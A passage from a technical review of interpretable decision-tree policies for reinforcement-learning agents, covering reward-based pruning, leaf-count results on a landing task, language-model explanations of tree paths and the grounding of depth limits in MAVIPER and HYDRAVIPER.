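where Rᵢ₋₁ is the reward in the previous round, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one round, Φ is a fixed floor, and Γ is the original tree's reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160, so Γ is 190. If the last tree earned 185, the next one must earn at least 175. If the last one earned 165, the floor applies and the next must earn 160. If a lucky tree earned 230, the next has to earn only 190, so one good result doesn't block all further pruning.

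The next table shows some results for a version of the spacecraft-landing task, which counts as solved at a reward of 200.

| Leaves | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves earned much more than the trees with 116 and 126, so it can be worth pruning further even after the reward drops. But the rewards vary widely between episodes, and if someone picks the best of many tree sizes, part of its lead may be luck. A tree with 32 leaves also has twice as many as a full tree of depth four. Readers can't tell from the leaf count how long the remaining paths are, and path length matters more to them than the number of leaves, according to Piltaver and colleagues.

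The experiments involved only single agents. In a team, an engineer would have to test each pruned tree alongside the other agents' trees, because a branch that looks useless beside expert teammates may compensate for another tree's mistake. Average reward is also a weak safeguard for rare situations. If a branch prevents a collision in a situation that never comes up in the test runs, the method can remove the branch without lowering the measured reward.

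The paper recommends user studies to find out which measures match people's understanding. For now, its results show how small a tree can get before it performs badly, but they don't establish what size people can read.

### Turning a path into prose

A reader who wants to understand one decision may not need to see the tree. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to turn tree paths from the search-and-rescue game into prose explanations. In their study, participants predicted an agent's future actions more accurately with these explanations and found them as helpful for prediction as explanations written by a human expert.

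A fluent explanation can describe an agent's strategy correctly and still mislead readers about its goal. An expert checked samples of 20 explanations against what the agent was trying to do. For agents that explored first and were pursuing a long-term goal, explanations based on the tree path described the overall strategy correctly in 90% of cases but the specific goal in only 25%. Explanations based on a plain record of states and actions did worse, at 40% for the strategy and 5% for the goal.

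Zhang and colleagues also found that non-experts struggle to notice when a language model has invented a fact. Showing the path next to the explanation would let the reader check each statement against a test. This takes little time when the path has four tests. The explanation saves more reading when the path has 15, but it is also harder to check.

Each explanation covers one decision by one agent, even though the medic and the engineer work as a team. Explaining why they both went to the same room would require a path from each agent's tree and an explanation of how the two choices fit together.

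### Where the limits of four and six come from

The depth limits in the multi-agent papers are assumptions about how large a tree people can read. MAVIPER's limit of six is based on small trees' reputation for being easy to read, and the RGMDT paper relies on MAVIPER's limit. Chen and colleagues chose depth four for HYDRAVIPER as a good compromise between what the trees can express and how much computing they need.

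HYDRAVIPER openly describes its evaluation as "functionally grounded", a term from Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification of interpretability tests. The most convincing tests in that classification have people do the real task, and the next most convincing have people do a simplified version. Functionally grounded tests use no people and rely on a substitute measure, which researchers should first validate with human readers. HYDRAVIPER's substitutes are the trees' performance and the time needed to produce them. These matter for deployment but don't measure whether a traffic engineer can understand a tree.

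For explaining a single decision, four or six tests are well within the range that Piltaver and colleagues studied. For reading a whole tree, a depth of four can mean 16 leaves, somewhat more than the largest tree in their survey had, and a depth of six can mean 64, far more. A limit chosen for one tree also does not account for the size of the team. Seven trees of depth four can have 112 leaves in total, more than a single tree of depth six.
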